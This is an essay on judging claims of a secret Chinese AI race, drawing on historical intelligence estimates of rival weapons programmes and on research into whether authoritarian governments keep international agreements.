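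A speaker's interest in making a claim weakens it as evidence but doesn't turn it into evidence for the opposite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company seeking a defence contract would warn of a Chinese lead 90% of the time if the lead were real and 80% of the time if it were not. A reader who started at even odds should move to about 53% on hearing the warning. If an official with nothing to gain would give the same warning 90% of the time if the lead were real and 10% of the time if it were not, that reader should move to 90%. The company's warning should barely change the reader's view, and it would be a mistake to become less worried because of it.

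The critics also have interests that call for the same skepticism. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute favor caution, and their polls show public support for it. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also supported RAND and other groups that, by its own account, helped shape the Biden administration's China policy. Abiri works at a Chinese state university. These connections don't show that anyone is wrong, and it would be inconsistent to dismiss the critics over them while excusing Scale AI, or to do the reverse.

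### Questions to ask about a claim

When an executive, a senator or a campaigner says that China is secretly racing ahead, it helps to find out first who originally said so, because a claim that appears in ten places may have one source. For example, newspapers in many countries reported that the world believes China is winning, but all of those reports relied on one consultancy's poll. If the original speaker is anonymous, or is passing on what "everyone in Washington knows", the number of people repeating the claim doesn't make it more credible.

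The next question is what that person saw. Satellite photographs of a data centre, a published budget, a model that outsiders can test and a conversation at a conference are not equally good evidence. Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project was specific enough that officials could have asked who ran it, where it was and how Altman knew. The 74% who distrusted China's government had not seen how it behaves under an AI agreement, because no such agreement existed. Their answer reflects their opinion of that government, which may be well founded, but not any special knowledge of AI. Another question is which of the five claims the evidence supports. A new Chinese chip factory is evidence of ability, but people often cite such things as evidence of an intention to cheat.

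The last question is what the speaker gains if people believe the claim. The gain might be a contract, a weaker law, a larger budget or votes, which some politicians gained by warning of a Soviet "missile gap" in the late 1950s. Statements are most informative when they go against the speaker's interest, as when a contractor says the rival is further behind than people think, or a safety campaigner reports that a rival's laboratory has broken its promises. When a statement serves the speaker's interest, the reader needs other evidence. This applies equally to Nvidia's case for selling chips to China and Scale AI's case for spending more to beat China.

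## Past fears of rival weapons programmes, compared with what was later found

Governments have often had to guess what a closed rival was building, and in some cases archives, inspectors or an invading army later showed whether they were right. Three fears proved exaggerated: that Nazi Germany was close to an atomic bomb, that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, and that Iraq held stocks of banned weapons in 2003. Three others proved right, or too mild: that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing after a pause, that it was making biological weapons after signing a ban, and that Iraq was working on a nuclear bomb before 1991. The cases are discussed in date order because at least one of the later errors grew out of an earlier one.

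### The German atomic bomb

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, thought Germany was ahead of them. HistoryNet lists their reasons. German scientists had made the discovery on which a bomb depends, and had begun research on uranium two years before the Americans. The Germans also quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for one kind of reactor, after Allied commandos and bombers damaged it. These were good reasons to think that Germany could start a bomb programme, but much weaker evidence of whether it had built the factories that a bomb would need.

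By the end of 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided that an atomic bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into an industrial programme. The Allies did not know this, and the fact that Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel Prize winner, was still working in Germany was enough to keep them worried. Two Italian physicists told Allied intelligence officers that a German bomb would have taken at least a decade, according to the museum, but neither had worked for the Germans, so their opinion was only an informed guess.

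General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a unit of soldiers and scientists called the Alsos mission into Europe behind the advancing troops. In November 1944 it reached the university at Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several leading physicists. The physicists refused to talk, but they had left their papers behind. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from the papers that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit's later statement that the mission succeeded only because it arrived before anyone could remove or tamper with the documents.

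The fear had therefore lasted about two years longer than its cause. The American programme continued even after the fear had ended. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined to deter a German bomb, left at the end of 1944 after hearing that there wasn't one, and hardly anyone followed him. By then the project's leaders were close to having a bomb, and the war with Japan was not over.

### The missile gap

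In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, and within weeks it launched the first satellites. American analysts could follow the tests, but they knew very little about factories and launch sites. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts had accepted this as fact. Parkinson and Potter recount this in *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), a secret CIA history that the agency released in 2011.

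The American intelligence agencies agreed on a joint forecast in February 1960, though the Air Force dissented. Later analysis of the Soviet programme established the true figures.

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

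The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. American analysts had correctly observed the Soviet Union's repeated tests of a missile, but misread them as a sign that it would deploy that missile in large numbers. The missile was clumsy because its fuel could not stay in the tank for long and it needed an enormous amount of support equipment. The Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to field only a few and wait for a better design.

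Some of the evidence against a gap was available before the forecast. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts noted that the Soviet Union had carried out only 15 tests since November, rather than the 20 to 30 the panel had expected, and inferred that it was not running a crash programme. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range itself. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and there was little sign of them. The Air Force concluded from the same lack of evidence that the agencies were looking in the wrong places. The dispute became harder to settle on 1 May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph the most suspicious sites.

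The estimates also suited the people who made them. The estimate of August 1960 had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter describe as serving the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force, which operated American bombers and ICBMs, expected 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funding, expected about 200. The lower forecast was much closer to the true figure of 91, but it suited the services that made it just as well, so a reader in 1960 could not have used motive to decide which forecast to believe.

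American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960 and covered far more ground than the U-2 had. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, told them that Khrushchev's ICBM force was largely a bluff, though he warned that a real one would come. With this evidence, the agencies cut their estimate in September to between 10 and 25 launchers (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Even this was too high, and the Air Force still estimated about 50. The new evidence also improved the forecast for mid-1963, which was now 75 to 125 launchers, a range that contained the true number.

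The same estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. West Germans therefore had good reason to worry about Soviet missiles in 1961, even though Americans had overestimated the threat from long-range ones.

### The Soviet return to nuclear testing

Three weeks before the agencies abandoned the idea of a missile gap, a different fear about the Soviet Union came true. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Each government had announced its own pause, which no treaty required. American opponents of the pause feared that the Soviet Union would test secretly underground, or would use the time to prepare more tests and resume when it was ready.

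On 31 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb the next day. More than 50 tests followed in little over two months, including the largest explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. Preparations for a series of that size must have begun before the announcement. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the bombs, later recalled that Khrushchev had told the weapons scientists of the decision in July, while diplomats were still talking in Geneva. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet explosion.

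Whether the Soviet Union cheated by resuming nuclear tests, as people often say it did, depends largely on whether France counted as a Western power. The Soviet government had said it would not test again unless the Western powers did. France, an American ally that had never joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. Khrushchev could also point to President Eisenhower's announcement on 29 December 1959 that the American pledge would expire at the end of the year. After that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it promised to give notice first. Still, it is hard to believe that four French tests were the real reason for more than 50 Soviet ones.

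The opponents correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would prepare in secret and resume testing when it chose. No evidence ever supported their other fear, that it would test secretly during the pause. In the summer of 1961, a panel of scientists told President Kennedy that hidden tests were possible but that there was no evidence of any. Western instruments detected the September explosions at once. Preparations, unlike tests, were easy to hide, so the West had little warning that the pause was about to end.

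### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, the Soviet Union and many other states signed in 1972, bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, notes that the treaty has no means of checking compliance. The treaty also allows research for vaccines and other peaceful purposes, which uses much of the same equipment as weapons work.

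The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme at about the same time as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise, whose laboratories tried to make anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases more useful as weapons. Genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites, according to *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999).

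The programme was enormous even by the lowest estimate, and the government had promised not to have one. Nobody outside Russia can say exactly how large it was. Davis puts the staff at 50,000 or more, with another 15,000 or so in the defence ministry's own institutes. The GAO gives a total of 60,000, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives about 70,000. The last two figures both come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, so they don't independently confirm each other. In his *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), he told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees.

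Western governments missed most of the Soviet biological weapons programme for 17 years. Davis blames what he calls nuclear blindness, the belief that only the size of the explosion matters. After President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, the experts retired or moved elsewhere, and intelligence agencies closed the desks that followed the subject. As late as 1979, a senior British official called the threat nebulous.

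The first strong sign was an accident in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, where people began to die of anthrax in April 1979. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published a vague report of thousands of deaths that October. American analysts then went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the spring, and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19. The true toll was at least 68. The Soviet authorities acknowledged 66 deaths and witnesses spoke of about 105, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

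By March 1980 American intelligence had correctly concluded that the Soviet Union still had an active biological weapons programme at Sverdlovsk. The Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980) records that analysts gave this a "high probability" and had long suspected the site. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were probably involved in the outbreak but thought the evidence of current production was too weak.

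The Soviet Union blamed tainted meat, and some capable people believed it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, doubted the American account from the start. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual, and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. The Reagan administration was also accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called yellow rain in South-East Asia. Meselson helped to investigate that charge, which nobody ever substantiated. When Soviet scientists brought autopsy data to the United States in 1988, he called the meat story "completely plausible", and he told the Senate much the same a year later.

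After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson went to the city and changed his mind. Autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson's team reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter. Meselson's earlier mistake was reasonable, since the Soviet authorities had chosen which evidence a foreign scientist would see. The accusers were right about Sverdlovsk but wrong about yellow rain in the same years, so their record on one charge was a poor guide to the other.

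The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only when insiders left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Britain and the United States protested in private. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes Kremlin papers in which Soviet leaders debated how to keep up the cover story. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation a year later. "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush," he said, complaining that his own officials had tried to hide the truth from him too. If he was right, some officials in a closed state may break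 an agreement that their leader signed in good faith.

The Soviet Union also feared a rival programme that no longer existed. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) says that distrust of Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons helped shape Soviet policy. The United States really had given them up. It had let reporters watch it destroy the weapons, and in 1972 it showed a Soviet delegation round the former laboratories, though the head of the delegation complained that the visit was superficial. For years afterwards the KGB told Soviet scientists that the Americans were still making biological weapons and that they must make them too.

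Senior intelligence officers probably knew better. The scientists who promoted the programme had another motive, since Soviet biology was short of money and the military had plenty. Former weapons scientists recall Yuri Ovchinnikov, the most influential of the promoters, saying that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten drugs but everyone would support one weapon. Still, the episode suggests that an open state may not reassure a closed one simply by letting it look, because officials who find a threat useful can go on believing in it even after touring an empty building.

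### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors who regularly visited the country. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared. The inspectors had no practical way to look for undeclared material or buildings.

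Western governments suspected by 1990 that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, but they badly underestimated what he had built. When the air war over Kuwait began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, according to the US Air Force's official survey of the war. After Iraq's defeat, the United Nations (UN) Security Council sent inspectors with much wider powers, and they found more than 20. At some of these sites, Iraqi engineers had been using huge electromagnets to enrich uranium, the hardest step in making a bomb. The United States had used that method in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for it.

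The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, later confirmed how advanced the programme had been. The investigators called it mature and significant, and said that Saddam at first tried to conceal all of it, according to the findings reproduced in SourceWatch's *Iraq Survey Group*. Charles Duelfer, the group's head, recalled in testimony to Congress in October 2004 that senior Iraqis thought they had blundered by invading Kuwait before the bomb was ready, according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005).

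Even the stronger inspections did not find everything quickly. Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law and the manager of the weapons programmes, arranged for bomb designs and a few physical items to be hidden from the inspectors, and the concealment worked until he fled to Jordan in 1995. Iraq also told inspectors in 1991 that it had never had an offensive biological programme, but Davis reports that Iraq later said it had readied 25 missiles with biological warheads at the end of 1990.

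### Iraq's weapons in 2003

Officials had been fooled once and had good reason to distrust Iraq's denials. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and against its Kurdish citizens. It had lied to inspectors for years and could not account for all the weapons it said it had destroyed. In 1999 Davis wrote that the UN inspectors had no confidence that Iraq had given up biological weapons, which fairly described the evidence at the time.

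By 2002 the American government was stating this suspicion as fact. "There is no doubt that Saddam Hussein now has weapons of mass destruction," Vice President Cheney said that August. Officials cited aluminium tubes that they said were for enriching uranium, drones that might spread germs, and reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. Some of the most alarming claims, about mobile biological weapons laboratories, came mainly from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who admitted years later that he had made them up.

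After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, with about 1,750 staff, visited 1,200 suspected sites and found no stockpiles. Kerr reports in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war. The few chemical shells and rockets that turned up dated from before that war. The Iraqi government had destroyed its biological weapons in secret, so it had no good way to prove they were gone.

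Duelfer did find other violations. Iraq had developed missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and its intelligence service ran small undeclared laboratories. The budget of the government's weapons industry grew from about $7.8 million in 1998 to $350 million in 2001, with most of the money spent on conventional arms. By 2003 Iraq could have made mustard gas within months if Saddam had ordered it. The British Iraq Inquiry quotes the group's judgement that Saddam wanted to end the sanctions and preserve the ability to rebuild his weapons. In terms of the five claims, officials in 2002 were broadly right about intent, partly right about ability, and wrong about what Iraq had.

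Saddam behaved as if he had something to hide, and he benefited from the doubt, because Iran might attack an Iraq it knew was unarmed. But he also wanted the sanctions lifted, and the inspections had proved far more intrusive than he expected, so keeping actual weapons was too risky. Duelfer found that some of Saddam's closest advisers did not know whether the weapons existed. Even an American spy at the top of the Iraqi government might have sincerely reported that they did.

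Politics alone does not explain the error, because intelligence services in many countries, including some that opposed the war, also believed that Iraq had kept something. American analysts had few sources in Iraq and little contact with it. PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004) reports that Duelfer told reporters the analysts had lacked "ground truth". UN inspectors were out of Iraq from December 1998 until November 2002. After they returned, they found no stockpiles in almost four months of work, and the invasion began before they could finish. The analysts had learned from 1991 that Iraq hid things, and by 2003 they would have accepted almost nothing Iraq could show them as a sign of innocence.

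### What separated the two groups

The table sets out the six cases. The column on evidence covers what officials had when they formed the fear, before the decisive discovery.

| Case | Feared | Found | Evidence at the time | Inspection | Visibility | Who gained from the fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1942–45 | A bomb before the Allies had one | Small research effort, no bomb | Head start, famous scientists, heavy water | None until troops arrived | Low in wartime | No clear beneficiary |
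| Missile gap, 1957–61 | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 | 4 | Missile tests, Khrushchev's boasts | None, then satellites | High from above | Air Force, critics of Eisenhower, Khrushchev |
| Iraq, 2003 | Stocks of chemical and biological weapons, nuclear revival | No stocks, some banned missiles | Past use and deceit, defectors, disputed purchases | Absent for four years, then cut short | Low for germs, higher for nuclear plants | Advocates of invasion |
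| Soviet testing, 1961 | Secret preparation and a sudden return | More than 50 tests in about two months | Distrust, no formal commitment | None | Preparations low, explosions very high | Opponents of a test ban |
| Soviet germs, 1972–92 | A limited illegal programme | About 60,000 staff | An outbreak, émigré reports, satellite pictures | None until 1991 | Low | Few before 1980, then critics of arms control |
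| Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 | An attempt to get a bomb | A mature programme on more than 20 sites | Purchases abroad, suspicion of Saddam | Declared material only | Fairly high, but overlooked | Few before 1990, then advocates of war |

The exaggerated fears and the accurate ones mostly rested on different kinds of evidence. In each exaggerated case, officials inferred a threat from what the rival could do, had done before or said about itself. Nobody had seen a German bomb factory, a field of Soviet launchers or an Iraqi stockpile. The accusers of 1980, in contrast, could point to deaths downwind of a suspicious building. But suspicion of the Soviet Union before September 1961 also rested mostly on distrust and inference, and it proved correct. Indirect evidence is therefore a reason for low confidence both that a fear is right and that it is exaggerated.

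Insiders settled more of these disputes than any other source. Penkovsky and Pasechnik were valuable because other people could test what they said. Penkovsky brought thousands of pages of Soviet military documents, and satellite photographs supported his account. Pasechnik named institutes that foreign experts could later visit. Curveball was an important exception, because American analysts never managed to check his story with him in person.

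The IAEA inspected Iraq throughout the 1980s and missed its bomb programme, so the presence of inspectors proves very little unless they can go where the host does not want them. Inspectors had that power in the 1990s and did better than most people realised. Iraq gave up or destroyed nearly everything, partly because it feared they would find it. Western governments did not believe it had done so, because inspectors cannot easily show that a country has nothing left.

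The direction of the errors depended partly on how visible the activity was. As Inlow saw, a lack of visible construction was strong evidence that a missile programme was small, but it was weak evidence about a germ programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst starts at even odds and sees no sign of a programme. If a large missile force would escape notice 10% of the time, the chance that it exists falls to about 9%. If a germ programme would escape notice 80% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%. The Air Force refused to lower its missile estimate when it should have, while Western governments in the 1970s were reassured by a lack of news about germ weapons.

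Iraq's use of magnets in its nuclear programme shows that size alone is not always enough to expose a weapons programme. The programme needed large buildings and thousands of knowledgeable scientists, but analysts still overlooked most of it because they were searching for the methods they would have chosen themselves.

Some of these errors may reflect who stood to gain from the estimates. Powerful groups wanted high estimates of Soviet missiles in 1960 and of Iraqi weapons in 2002, and both estimates were far too high. Hardly anyone's budget depended on finding Soviet germ laboratories in 1975, and nobody found them. Organisations plausibly look hardest for the threats that justify them and neglect the rest. This does not explain the German case, in which the fear was sincere and held mostly by scientists.

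### Why six cases cannot give a base rate

The six cases were chosen to include three exaggerated fears and three that were not, so they do not show that about half of such fears are exaggerated. Estimating the true rate would take a complete list of comparable fears, or a fair sample of one, and nobody has such a list for suspected weapons programmes. Famous cases are mostly those with dramatic endings, and accurate estimates get less attention. For example, there was no hearing when an agency estimated a rival's tank production to within 10%.

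Historians can't count a weapons programme that a state has successfully hidden, so the record undercounts both fears that were right and programmes that nobody feared. Without a failed filter and a few defectors, for example, outsiders might still believe that the Soviet biological weapons programme was small or never existed. The record of that programme is still incomplete, because Russia has never opened the defence ministry's biological institutes to foreign inspectors.

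The six cases are also not independent of each other. Three concern the Soviet government and two concern Saddam's, and the mistake of 2003 followed partly from the discovery of 1991. Whether a fear counts as "right" or "exaggerated" also depends on how precisely it was stated. In 1960 it was true that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs, but the prediction that it would have 140 by the next summer was wrong. Researchers have collected larger and more systematic sets of cases on whether states keep their agreements, a narrower question that is better suited to counting.

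All six fears were about authoritarian states, so they cannot show that such states are worse than others. The mistaken Soviet belief about American germ laboratories is the only example here of an authoritarian state's fear about a democracy.

### Where AI resembles missiles, and where it resembles germs

Training a frontier model is currently more like building missiles than growing anthrax, because it needs so much compute. Inlow's method of working out what a programme of a given size must leave behind, and then looking for it, therefore applies directly to AI. Anyone who claims that a rival is secretly training models far larger than any it has released should be able to say roughly how many chips and how much power that would take, and where these might be.

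But a data centre, unlike a missile silo, has many uses. Companies train new models in the same kind of building where they answer customers' questions, much as Soviet engineers could make vaccines or weapons in the same fermenters. The CIA could learn nearly everything it needed to know from a satellite photograph of a launch pad, but a photograph that reveals a data centre's capacity doesn't show what that capacity is used for. A secret AI programme would also have far better cover than Biopreparat did, because most of the civilian work would be genuine.

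The number of people a programme needs also affects how easily rivals can detect it. Duelfer told the Senate that a nuclear weapons programme takes thousands of knowledgeable scientists, a chemical one hundreds, and a biological one perhaps a couple of dozen. AI work varies in a similar way. A first attempt at a frontier model takes large teams and a great deal of hardware, whereas adapting an existing model for military hacking, or copying a foreign model's abilities by distillation, takes fewer people and much less equipment. A government could therefore be fairly confident about the size of a rival's biggest training runs and still not know about smaller projects, some of which might matter more. If better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability, more AI work would come closer to the small scale of a biological weapons programme.

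The magnets also suggest that analysts who count only the newest American chips would miss a rival that used large numbers of older or home-made ones, along with more electricity than any American company would accept. The test pause of 1958–61 shows that a government can respect a limit for nearly three years while preparing for its end. Under a pause on large training runs, a state could keep stockpiling chips, building power stations and designing the next model without breaking any rule, unless the agreement covered those activities too.

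## Whether authoritarian governments break agreements more often

Anyone who expects China to break an AI agreement because it is authoritarian is assuming that authoritarian governments break more agreements than open ones. Political scientists have tested this on monetary commitments and military alliances, where there are enough cases to count. Arms control is closer to a pause on AI, but there are far fewer cases, and nobody seems to have published a breach rate for each type of government. In a conference abstract, *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, Schmid says that nobody has systematically investigated the general question. Schmid plans to show invented treaties to 2,000 senior officials in ten countries and ask which ones they would want their governments to comply with.

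### Why open governments might keep more promises

Leaders in open states may lose support at home if they break a promise, a penalty that political scientists call an audience cost. Voters may decide that the leader is dishonest, or worry that other countries will stop trusting theirs, and the opposition has a strong incentive to remind them of the broken promise before the next election.

Voters can only punish breaches they know about, so exposure matters too. Reporters, courts, legislative committees and employees who leak documents make a breach harder to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader would lose 10 points of support if a secret breach came out. The expected loss is 6 points if the chance of exposure is 60%, but 1 point if the chance is 10%, even if the public is just as strict. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, which estimates these costs from disputes between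 states, finds that a free press has an important effect on them, separately from regime type.

People in China seem to mind when their government goes back on its word. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) describes survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, who disapproved of empty threats and commitments because they worried about China's reputation. But Chinese newspapers are unlikely to report a secret training run that broke an agreement.

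Voters in open states may also punish broken agreements less than the theory requires. Chaudoin's *Promises or policies?*, an experiment on trade agreements, found that people who already had an opinion on free trade reacted only weakly to news that a policy broke an agreement. People without an opinion cared more about the promise. Most Americans already distrust the Chinese government on AI, so a president who quietly broke an AI agreement with China might not lose much support.

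### Elections and powerful insiders

Elections can undo a promise as well as protect it, because voters may replace the leader who made it with someone who opposed it. In 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed those limits the following year. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) found in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* that a government's partisan shift to the left or right affected whether it complied with commitments to open its capital markets.

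This may be a growing problem in the United States. *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, argues that a polarised Congress is less able to check presidents, who increasingly make executive agreements instead of treaties, which need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An AI agreement with China would probably take that form, and the next president could drop it without asking Congress.

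Democracies' alliances appear to be more stable than those of non-democracies. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, found that when a leader with a different base of support took over, non-democracies became more likely to abandon an alliance early, while the change had little effect in democracies.

Most authoritarian leaders need the support of generals or party officials, who may remove a leader for embarrassing the country. In military disputes, democracies are no better at signalling their resolve than most types of authoritarian government. The main exceptions are personalist regimes, where one leader can stop the elite from organising, and certain monarchies. Chyzh (2014) found a similar pattern in international agreements, where only "bossism", the rule of one dominant person through a party, seemed to lack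 the constraints that make other governments comply.

It therefore matters which type China is. China had a fairly collective leadership for decades after Mao, but under Xi Jinping it has abolished the presidential term limit and purged many senior officials, which brings it closer to bossism. Insiders are also less reliable as a check when the breach is secret, because they may be part of it. Soviet leaders helped maintain the cover story for Biopreparat, so they were unlikely to punish anyone for running it.

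### Monetary commitments

Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty, a government can promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions, such as imports and interest. The promise is voluntary but permanent, and the IMF publishes data on each country's policies, so breaches are unusually easy to count. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) used these data to examine which committed governments imposed restrictions between 1982 and 1995, adjusting for economic pressures and for what neighbouring countries did.

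Democracy had no detectable effect on compliance. Its estimated effect was about a seventh of the standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate might be off by chance. Earlier work by Simmons had found that, among countries that had joined the IMF by 1980, democracies complied less. The rule of law mattered much more. With other factors held constant, a country that scored 5.7 on a six-point scale of respect for courts and orderly institutions was 45 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than one that scored 2.3.

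Individual countries' records do not closely follow regime type either. Between 1967 and 1997, Britain had restrictions in 16% of the years in which it was committed, Italy in 26% and Iceland in 64%. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had none. China, India and Poland had made the commitment only recently and still had restrictions. Simmons counted every restriction as a breach, although the IMF may have temporarily approved some of them.

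A Gulf oil exporter with plenty of foreign currency has little reason to restrict payments, so its clean record may not reflect any particular respect for promises. Compliance rates generally have this problem because states tend to sign agreements to do what they already intend to do. In the same data, committed countries restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations and uncommitted ones in 76%, but von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, showed that most of the change came before countries signed. In roughly the four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, partly because the IMF encouraged countries to sign once they were ready.

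Simmons had estimated that the commitment itself reduced the chance of restrictions by about 18 percentage points. After correcting for unmeasured reasons for signing, such as a government's general attitude to open markets, von Stein concluded that the commitment had little effect of its own. The size of that correction is disputed, but the problem it addresses is real. A pause on frontier training would require governments to stop something they are doing and want to continue, so a good record of keeping easier promises is weak evidence that they would keep this one.

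### Alliances

The stakes of alliances are closer to those of an AI agreement, and democracies looked more reliable in the early studies. *Democratic states and commitment in international relations* (Gaubatz 1996) found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than others. How long an alliance lasts is only a rough guide to whether its members keep their word, so *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) examined what allies did when war came. It found that they fulfilled their commitments about 75% of the time, and that non-democracies and major powers were more likely to break them.

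Part of the democratic advantage may come from careful drafting. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue in *Careful Commitments* that democratic leaders expect a violation to hurt them politically, so they make more limited promises, which are easier to keep. If so, audience costs affect what open states sign as well as how they behave afterwards.

Democracies also tend to be in safer regions. Gibler and Nieman (2019), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, analysed how alliances ended between 1920 and 2001, and modelled regime type together with the political environment. They found that alliances in dangerous regions were unreliable and that those in peaceful regions held, mostly because nobody tested them. Once they accounted for the environment, democracies and other states were equally reliable. They give the example of France, which abandoned Czechoslovakia, a fellow democracy,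 in 1938.

This adjustment might remove too much of the difference between regimes. Gibler and Nieman think that peace helps to produce democracy, but if democracy also helps to keep a region peaceful, some of the reliability they attribute to the region is due to democracy. The true difference in alliance reliability could be anywhere from zero to the modest democratic advantage found in the earlier studies.

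### Arms control agreements, kept and broken

Most research on regime type and arms control has not measured compliance. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control* summarises Tobias Risse's global study of which states support such agreements. Democracies were more supportive of limits on conventional weapons, but more supportive of nuclear limits only when other democracies had proposed them.

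The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, is much more pessimistic about authoritarian rivals. It argues that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical, and that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Two examples that fit this account are Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, and Russia's development of a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which led the United States to withdraw in 2019. But a list of violations doesn't show how often these governments break agreements, because it leaves out the ones they kept.

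Authoritarian governments appear to have kept several arms control agreements. After signing the INF Treaty in 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles, over twice as many as the United States, and let American inspectors check. It also stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after signing a ban in 1963. China signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, and international monitors have not identified a Chinese nuclear explosion since then. American officials have accused China of hiding small tests, which China denies.

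Open states have broken promises too. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without declaring it to the IAEA, and had separated a little plutonium in 1982. The quantities were far too small for a bomb, and the government said it had not authorised the work. Although South Korea had changed from a dictatorship to a democracy between the two experiments, the later one stayed secret for four years. No newspaper or court uncovered it, and the government disclosed it after accepting stricter inspection rules.

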